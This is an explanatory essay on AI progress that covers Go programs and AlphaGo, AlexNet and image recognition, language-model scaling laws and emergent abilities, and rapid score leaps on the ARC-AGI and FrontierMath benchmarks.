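Go is much harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, chess allows 400 positions and Go more than 130,000. The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

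Progress in Go sped up in 2006, when programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, a program using this method plays many partly random games to the end, counts the wins, and gives more time to the moves that do best. Programs no longer depended on a hand-written formula for judging unfinished positions, which was very difficult to write for Go. They soon reached the rank of advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board, and by 2011 the program Zen was a strong amateur on the full 19×19 board.

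The method could also use large amounts of hardware. In 2008 the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, which caused a sharp peak in the cost of the machines used for Go. So the change of slope came partly from hardware, because the better algorithm gave people a reason to spend more on computing.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 rating points in Go, nearly the same as in chess. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation in Go ratings. This is consistent with larger changes of method in Go's history, but the data are also noisier because the ratings had to be inferred from opponents' ranks and the handicaps they gave.

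### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described defeating a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

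AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. The policy network suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most others. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to play every game to the end. DeepMind first trained the policy network on moves by skilled human players, then improved it through self-play. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, self-play took a week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), and training the value network on 30 million games took another week on 50 GPUs.

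AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware to play. Android Authority lists 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs for the single-machine version, and 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs for the distributed one. Accounts differ on the hardware used against Lee Sedol. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says AlphaGo used about the same computing power as against Fan Hui, while Thompson and colleagues give 1,920 processors, 280 GPUs and 48 of Google's own AI chips. They estimate, very roughly, that this was 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

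AlphaGo's rivals used far less hardware. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) couldn't find an earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 GPUs. In DeepMind's tests, adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. With a single GPU, it was only slightly better than the best rival programs. In *Performance Trends in AI*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) noted that AlphaGo's rating rose roughly linearly, or even more slowly, as its hardware grew exponentially.

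### Whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) does not include Go among its 21 cases, but its method can be roughly applied to Go. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 84 points a year on average. AlphaGo's largest version was at least 800 points stronger than its smallest, which was already slightly ahead of competing programs. At the average rate, an 800-point gain would take nine or ten years, but AlphaGo made it in about one. That is near the threshold for a substantial discontinuity and far below the hundred years of progress required for a large one.

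This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The two sets of ratings may not be comparable, and the average of 84 includes AlphaGo and its successors, which probably makes the jump look smaller in years. On the other hand, programs had improved faster than usual since 2006. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage says was only one year off. Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and that even that lead might disappear after accounting for its hardware, its training data and its team of 15 to 20 people.

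That adjustment is difficult, though, because nobody had run the rival programs on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's to see how much they would gain. Comparing only the hardware used during play also leaves out much of the computing, since even the single-GPU version used networks that DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concluded instead that small improvements in technique need not produce small improvements in performance. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go. His general point is right, but AlphaGo is weak evidence that a small idea can cause a leap by itself, because its computing power and staff also increased sharply. Much of its advance seems to have come from using computing power that was already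 available, with Google suddenly spending on Go what computer companies had spent on chess for decades.

AlphaGo's leap also looked larger because it happened near the top of the human range. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took around fifty. But AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in 19 months. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have let the same method go from amateur to superhuman play in one step.

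### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used cases like these to argue that general methods that can use growing amounts of computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. He called the lesson bitter because researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs and losing to simpler methods that use more computing power.

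Deep Blue fits this well. It won by searching very fast, while some earlier programs that tried to form strategies as people do had been less successful. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017, fits even better because it learned only from games against itself. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5,135, while the World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie at about 3,700.

The main reply is that someone has to discover the general method, and that a good method can replace enormous amounts of hardware. Go programmers had computers before 2006 but not Monte Carlo tree search. Deep Blue's team consulted grandmasters, and Brundage points out that AlphaGo's designers included people who knew Go well and used some hand-made features in its search. Sutton's rule can still hold, because it is about which methods win in the long run, and the winners in both games did rely on search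 or learning. It is much less useful for estimating how much computing a given advance needs. Okun, reporting from the 2017 match against Ke Jie, wrote that the version of AlphaGo playing there used a tenth of the computation of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier.

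## Image recognition in 2012: what the best-known leap shows

People who expect AI to leap once computers are fast enough often point to AlexNet, a neural network that won a photo-labelling contest in 2012. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. AlexNet's basic method was more than twenty years old and had long been out of favour, but a year later most of the contestants were using it.

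### From digits to traffic signs

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, thinks this was the earliest real-world use of a network trained from end to end with backpropagation, which works backwards from each error and adjusts every number in the network to reduce it. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same small detectors to every part of the image and had far fewer numbers to learn. It had only 1,000 neurons, its basic calculating units, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Apart from those sizes, Karpathy found the paper remarkably modern.

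For the next twenty years such networks stayed small. Training a big one could take months on an ordinary processor, and backpropagation's corrections faded as they passed through many layers. Many researchers turned to more complicated methods. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the record error rate fell only from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.39% in 2006.

Chipmakers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, but GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which is also what training neural networks requires. Until 2007, programmers had to express other calculations as graphics operations. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released a general programming language for its GPUs. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used a GPU to train networks up to 70 times faster than a two-core processor could. A network with 100 million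 adjustable numbers, or parameters, took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in earlier work had fewer than 4 million parameters.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, then tested whether the complicated methods were necessary. They used a large, plain network without convolution, and slightly distorted the training images before every pass so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their largest network, with 12 million parameters, trained for 114.5 hours on one graphics card and set a record error rate of 0.35%. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed roughly six months. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

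More records followed quickly. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) averaged the answers of several networks and reached an error rate of 0.31%. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) did the same with convolutional networks and reached 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. They also trained a network to recognise 3,755 Chinese characters, and said the training would have taken more than a year without GPUs.

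These networks had beaten people at one task before AlexNet. In a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest, they made half as many errors as human test subjects and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls this the first superhuman result in a controlled contest of visual pattern recognition, but adds that traffic signs are a very restricted subject and that children are still much better at recognising things in general.

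### ImageNet and AlexNet

Photographs of ordinary objects vary far more than images of digits or signs, so a network needs many more examples. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, provided over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, labelled by people recruited online. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

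*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, their 2012 competition entry. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons in eight layers, five of them convolutional. It trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, going through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five lowered this to 16.4%. Adding two more that had first trained on all of ImageNet lowered it to 15.3%. The runner-up, which used no neural network, had an error of 26.2%.

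The table uses results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for 2015, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2012 figure is the result without the extra training data.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
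| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The winning error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. AlexNet therefore looks more like the first year of a much faster trend than a single leap. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on this test, and the winners first did better than that in 2015, three years after AlexNet.

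### What the field had been waiting for

The 2012 result combined labelled data, graphics chips and new training techniques. We can judge how much each mattered by asking what researchers could do without it.

The data alone were not enough, since every team had the same photographs from 2010 onwards and the best 2012 entry without a neural network did no better than the 2011 winner. Graphics chips alone were not enough either. In 2011 a team from Amsterdam and Trento trained a conventional classifier on a GPU. The team won the object-location part of the contest, but its labelling error was 31.0%, well above the winner's.

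But AlexNet could hardly have worked without a large dataset. Most earlier collections held only tens of thousands of images. Even AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs were too few for its 60 million parameters, so the network tended to memorise its examples instead of learning to generalise. Krizhevsky and colleagues cropped and mirrored the photographs to make 2,048 times as many. Without this, they said, they would have had to use much smaller networks.

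AlexNet could have been trained without graphics chips, but it would have taken far longer or required far more processors. Cireşan and colleagues reported that graphics chips were 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. At that rate, training AlexNet once, which took 10 to 12 card-days, would have taken about one and a half to three years on an ordinary processor. Someone with a large enough budget could have used thousands of processors instead. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores at Google in three days. Graphics chips made this kind of work feasible for three people at the University of Toronto.

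Some of the training techniques improved accuracy a little, while others made such a large network practical. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that one way of adjusting the neurons' outputs cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a change in how layers summarise each other's outputs cut it by 0.3. Both gains were small compared with the eight-point gap between a single AlexNet and the runner-up. A simpler rule for when a neuron responds made a small test network learn six times faster, and the researchers said they could not have experimented with networks of AlexNet's size without it. Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step, which made it harder for the network to memorise its training images.

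Much as Hippke did with chess, Karpathy applied modern techniques, including dropout, to the digits used in 1989. According to a Chinese summary of his post, *深度神经网络* ("deep neural networks"), this cut the test error by 60%. Researchers in 1989 therefore lacked good techniques as well as fast computers. But they would have had trouble finding those techniques on their own machines, which took about 3,000 times as long as today's to run the same training.

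None of the three ingredients was enough by itself. The data and the programmable chips arrived within a few years of each other, so the ImageNet results cannot show which one set off the leap. The smaller tests are more informative. MNIST, with 60,000 training images, had been available since 1998, but its record error rate started falling quickly in 2010, when Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics card. The traffic-sign network learned from fewer than 27,000 images. Cheap computing therefore seems to have been the more general trigger, with a large dataset also needed for photographs.

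The 2012 leap was mainly a case of released compute. The record error rate on handwritten digits had been nearly flat for seven years and then fell by about 40% in two, so progress did accelerate. If neural networks had merely crossed a threshold by becoming good enough for photographs, the digit record would have continued on its old trend.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which lacked suitable hardware for decades. Researchers had backpropagation and convolution by the 1980s, but ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel, which makes them bad at the enormous multiplications that deep networks need. Most of the parallel machines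 that companies built, such as the Connection Machine that frustrated Moravec, suited logic programs better. Hooker calls the GPU a "fluke" because its designers had games in mind. She notes that a year after Google's experiment with 16,000 processor cores, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, also wrote that the available tools had greatly influenced neural network research.

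Bad luck with hardware delayed neural networks by perhaps a decade, and the rest of the wait was for computers in general to get faster. Cireşan and colleagues calculated that ordinary computers became more than 60,000 times faster between 1991 and 2011, or about 1.7 times faster each year. At that pace, the further speedup of 50 to 100 times from GPUs equalled seven or eight years of progress. A researcher in 1991 with a chip a hundred times better suited to neural networks would still have run them tens of thousands of times slower than Cireşan did. Without GPUs, the delay might have been longer than eight years, because by 2009 single processors were running into power limits and no longer getting faster at their earlier rate.

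Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her more recent example of a possible loser is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, so researchers have little chance to find out how good large ones would be. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) counts AlexNet among the lottery's benefits, since GPUs concentrated effort on something that worked, but also warns that hardware built for today's models could hold back better ones. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can influence what chipmakers build.

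If Hooker is even partly right, the claim that AI advances as fast as computing power needs a qualification, because more computing power doesn't help every method equally. A chip that speeds up one method a hundredfold may barely speed up another, and measuring hardware in FLOP/s hides this difference.

### Three to six years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the size of the leap. The winning entry's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

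A linear scale is probably the wrong one, because going from 50% errors to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error rate counts equally, AlexNet was four years ahead. On a scale of one divided by the error rate, it was six years ahead. None of these estimates reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

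The result depends heavily on the earlier rate, which comes from a single pair of contests. Conventional methods made no further progress in 2012, so one could reasonably spread their 2.4-point gain over two years rather than one. AlexNet would then have been about 8, 10 or 13 years ahead of them, depending on the scale. The leap might then qualify as substantial, but it would still be far short of the hundred years required for a large one.

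Leaps of that size occur elsewhere. In the survey of 38 technological trends, Grace counted ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The most useful comparison is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909, so with enough range it would have been six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aeroplanes were so much faster than ships that AI Impacts calculates the flight put the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its previous trend.

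However good the method was, a large neural network could not enter a photograph-labelling contest until training took days instead of years. The conventional entries in that contest gave no hint of what was coming. There were signs elsewhere, in the digit and traffic-sign results of 2010 and 2011 and in the 2009 prediction by Raina and colleagues that larger networks might perform much better.

The comparison with aeroplanes fails because aeroplanes gained speed every year, while neural networks barely improved at recognising digits before 2010. Neural networks gained much of their advantage once they had the computing power.

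Grace also noticed that leaps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. When a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which materials superconduct by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, the record's growth rose from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. Image recognition fits the pattern, with a modest jump in 2012 followed by several years of unusually fast progress.

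### From one leap to general AI

People who cite AlexNet as evidence of a coming takeoff are using an analogy:

1. Image recognition leapt when the hardware became sufficient.
2. General AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, resembles image recognition.
3. So general AI will leap when the hardware becomes sufficient.

The claim about image recognition is mostly true, though the leap was modest when measured in years of progress and also needed a large dataset. But nobody knew in advance how much hardware would be enough, and Cireşan and colleagues found out by trying. If a theory identifies the right amount of computing only after the leap, we can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

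The resemblance between image recognition and general AI is much more doubtful. AlexNet did one narrow task, choosing among 1,000 labels, and even closely related tasks improved at other times. In another part of the ImageNet contest, programs had to find every object in a picture. The 2013 winner of that part still relied mainly on older methods and scored 22.6%. The best score improved to 43.9% in 2014, two years after AlexNet, though that entry used extra training data. General AI would have to master thousands of tasks, and leaps at different times would average out. The analogy would be stronger if one method worked for most of these tasks, since they could then improve together.

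Relying on a single test exaggerates the 2012 leap in image recognition. The leap came in the ImageNet contest, which had run only twice before. An index that combined tests of reading digits, recognising traffic signs, labelling photographs and finding objects would have shown rapid progress from 2010 to 2014, with no single year standing out as much.

Image recognition also had a ready-made method. The 1989 network already did on a small scale what AlexNet did on a large one, so researchers had good reason to think that more computing would help. Researchers disagree about whether general AI has such a method. If it doesn't, more hardware alone won't produce a leap, as McCarthy told Moravec. A new idea could still start one, but the history of graphics chips is little help in predicting when someone will have that idea.

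If the method does exist, the analogy has another problem. AlexNet used gaming graphics cards, whose computing power the field had barely used before. AI companies, with their billion-dollar data centres, have no similar stock of cheap, neglected computing power, unless a new kind of chip provides one.

Cheap computing also explains why progress stayed fast after 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and anyone with two graphics cards could try the method. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the 2014 contest drew 36. Companies could afford far more computing than AlexNet had used, and the amount used for the largest training runs grew very quickly from then on. A large company can easily pay for a thousand times as much computing as two graphics cards provide,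 but at constant prices, a thousand times a billion-dollar data centre would cost a trillion dollars.

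## Language models and hard tests: scores that stay near zero, then leap

After AlexNet, the combination of large networks, large datasets and graphics chips spread from photographs to text. A language model is a neural network that treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The examples don't need to be labeled by people, as ImageNet's photographs did, so almost any writing can serve as training data.

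Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3. If the probability were always one in two, the loss would be 0.7.

A language model's loss falls so smoothly as compute grows that a short formula can predict it. But on some hard tests, the best models scored near zero for months or years, then came close to 100%.

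### A formula for the error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss depends on training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of text. In each case they found a power law:

L(X) = (X₀ / X)^α

Here X is the quantity that grows, X₀ is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. The exponents were about 0.05 for compute, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens of text, as long as nothing else limited the model.

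With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that later studies added a constant to the formula because text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain however large the model.

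The law holds over many orders of magnitude, but researchers are still looking for the reason. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular explanation is that the law comes from power laws in the data, such as the one that relates a word's frequency to its frequency rank.

Scaling laws are much better evidence than anything Moravec had that growing computing power accelerates AI progress. More computing power reliably produced a better model, and researchers could predict roughly how much better. But the laws don't support the claim that slow early progress ends in a sudden takeoff. If compute doubles at a steady rate, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same small percentage every year.

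### The 2022 correction

For a while AI companies used their growing budgets badly. They kept building larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance. They fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

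where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text. The best N and D are the pair that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Because α and β turned out nearly equal, N and D should both grow about as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if the two exponents had differed, the best ratio of text to parameters would have changed as budgets grew.

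The rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens for each parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of its parameters and four times its data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run.

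That is a gain in algorithmic efficiency with no new hardware. The exact ratio matters less than the principle. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions later work that found fewer tokens per parameter were best with higher-quality text. Companies also train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models cost less to run.

### Fifty steps in a row

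*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, introduced the word "emergent" to the debate. It defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). Typically, models scored no better than chance up to some size, and larger models scored well above chance. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues documented over 100 such abilities. One was the ability to do arithmetic after seeing a few worked examples, which appeared in a model with 13 billion parameters trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

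In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the leaps in language models' test scores came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn a smooth improvement into a step, as summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). This explanation is simpler than minimum scale, where a method starts to work only above some amount of compute, though the leaps look like minimum scale at first.

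Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 0.5% of such problems (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will solve about 60%. The table shows a model whose error rate per step keeps halving.

| Error per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
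| 0.625% | 73% |

Each row improves on the one before by the same proportion. The rise in the right-hand column is threshold crossing, because someone who tracked the error per step could have predicted it. With only the right-hand column to go on, they would think the model made no progress for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve the problem. The example assumes that the steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake.

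A leap in scores can matter even when a finer measure improves smoothly. An engineer who needs the right answer has little use for a model that gets 45 of 50 steps right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. For forecasting, whether it is called emergent matters less than whether anyone was tracking the finer measure before the leap.

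### Leaps that remain on a smoother measure

Scoring does not seem to explain every leap, because a threshold can remain even under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave MMLU and a similar test in Chinese to copies of their models saved during training. Besides counting correct answers, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct choice and its Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

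Du and colleagues therefore suggested defining emergence by a model's loss rather than its size. If they are right, anything that lowers the loss, including a better balance of parameters and training text, should make the ability appear sooner.

Chance also affects scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in its answer. A chart with a single model at each size could therefore show a leap when larger models were only becoming more likely to succeed.

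*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports abrupt changes during training, which appeared at the same time in several continuous measures of the text a model produced. However, the models were small, and a change partway through one model's training is different from a leap between one model and a larger one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported leaps but not all. Researchers still can't generally tell which leaps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. So threshold crossing and something like minimum scale both seem to occur, and researchers can't distinguish them by test scores alone.

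### ARC-AGI: from colour puzzles to games

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, wants tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

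Large language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored only 5% in 2024. Programs built for the contest reached 55.5% by late 2024, so only the general-purpose models stayed near zero. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

The preview was a reasoning model. Such a model first learns to predict text, as other language models do. Its developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, writing out its working at length, and the training strengthens the working that led to correct answers. The model gets better at breaking a problem into parts, checking its steps and starting again after a mistake. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, compares the importance of this advance to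 that of the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, *ARC-AGI-2*, in 2025. In December that year, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A system the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. *ARC-AGI-2* was thus nearly solved less than two years after its release, while the first version took more than five.

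The third version replaced puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a level still loses credit for wasted moves. When the test came out on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%, while people could solve every game.

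ARC Prize now tests models on these games with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features that its own company designed. The model keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. The table shows record scores without these features.

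| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best at launch | 0.26% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize published the May score in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the 24 July score in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

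With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Many reports compare that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Memory also affected scores before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also suggest that memory raises scores. Some of the low scores of early 2026 may therefore reflect the test conditions as well as the models' ability.

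ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize describes the pattern as nearly binary, in that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. Scores would then leap one game at a time, because a model that only partly understands a game earns very little.

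By November, ARC Prize's list showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't separate the two harnesses, and it gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, so these figures do not continue the series in the table. The list also shows that success on one version is a poor guide to success on the next. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the first version in October 2026 and 0.42% on the third.

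### FrontierMath Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians, to its FrontierMath test. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch keeps all but two private so that models can't learn the answers beforehand.

| Problem set | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
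| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected in June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% |
| Corrected in June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% |

The launch figure comes from QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the 38% from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives Fable 5's score, and OpenAI gives Astra's. QbitAI puts Astra at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. It reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. All this took 14 months.

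Part of the jump from 38% to 88% comes from fixing errors in the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June update corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7. If the errors in all 19 made the grader reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would amount to about 61% of the sound problems. Digital Applied reports that the models' scores all rose after the correction, but their rankings changed little.

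Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set, along with their solutions. If its models had learned from them, they should have done better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead did worse on them, solving 25% compared with 55% of the other 20, though Epoch AI says the difference isn't statistically significant.

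A model can also reach a correct answer without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended. Epoch AI grades only the final answer, which a program can check. In its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another contributor, whose problem was still unsolved, thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

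### Why the scores leapt

Scores start near zero partly because people design new tests around what current models fail at, since a test that models already pass is useless for measuring progress. Epoch followed Tier 4 with a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, a score of 3%. Anyone who looks only at tests like these will see AI start near zero again and again, even if it is improving at a constant pace. But this selection of tests can't explain why the scores then rise so fast.

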